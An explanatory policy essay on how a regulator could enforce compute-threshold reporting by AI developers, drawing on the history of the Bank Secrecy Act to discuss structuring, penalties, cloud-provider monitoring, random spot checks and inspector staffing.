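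This is only one episode, and although it shows that more reports arrived, it doesn't show that they were accurate. Customers also increasingly evaded reporting by splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. An AI developer could similarly split up a training run.

A regulator can use both guidance and heavy fines if it distinguishes mistakes from lies. A first late report might lead to a phone call and a modest daily fine, and an honest error might lead to a correction. Heavy fines would apply when a developer knowingly files a false figure or hides a training run. An internal estimate that contradicts the filed report would be good evidence of intent, so the law should require developers to keep their estimates.

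Cloud companies could do some of the checking. Heim and colleagues suggest that these companies could alert the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of handing over all their customers' data. This would protect the secrets of most honest developers. But where a developer supplies its own compute or has close financial ties to a cloud company, Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, so government inspectors would have to do the checking.

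Egan and Heim thought the government could consider doing its own spot checks because so few companies would need that much compute. Suppose 30 companies have enough chips to cross a threshold. Twelve report that they have crossed it, and the other 18 must file a statement that they haven't. If the regulator checks each of the 18 with a probability of 13.3% a year, it will carry out an average of 2.4 checks a year.

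With so few checks, a regulator that draws for each company separately will select nobody in about one year in 13, so it should set a minimum number of checks per year. If it removes a company from the draw after a check, that company knows it can lie safely until the next round. The regulator should therefore include every company in each quarter's draw and adjust the odds to keep the same yearly rate.

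The regulator should check companies that look suspicious, but it also needs random checks, because a careful developer could learn the warning signs and avoid them.

The staff costs are manageable. If the regulator made three random and two targeted checks a year, and each took five people two months, it would need about four full-time inspectors. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, had funding for 350 staff in the 2024 federal budget, according to Egan and Heim. But even if the four inspectors caught every false report, a $3 million penalty cap would leave a developer that had saved $20 million by misreporting $17 million ahead.
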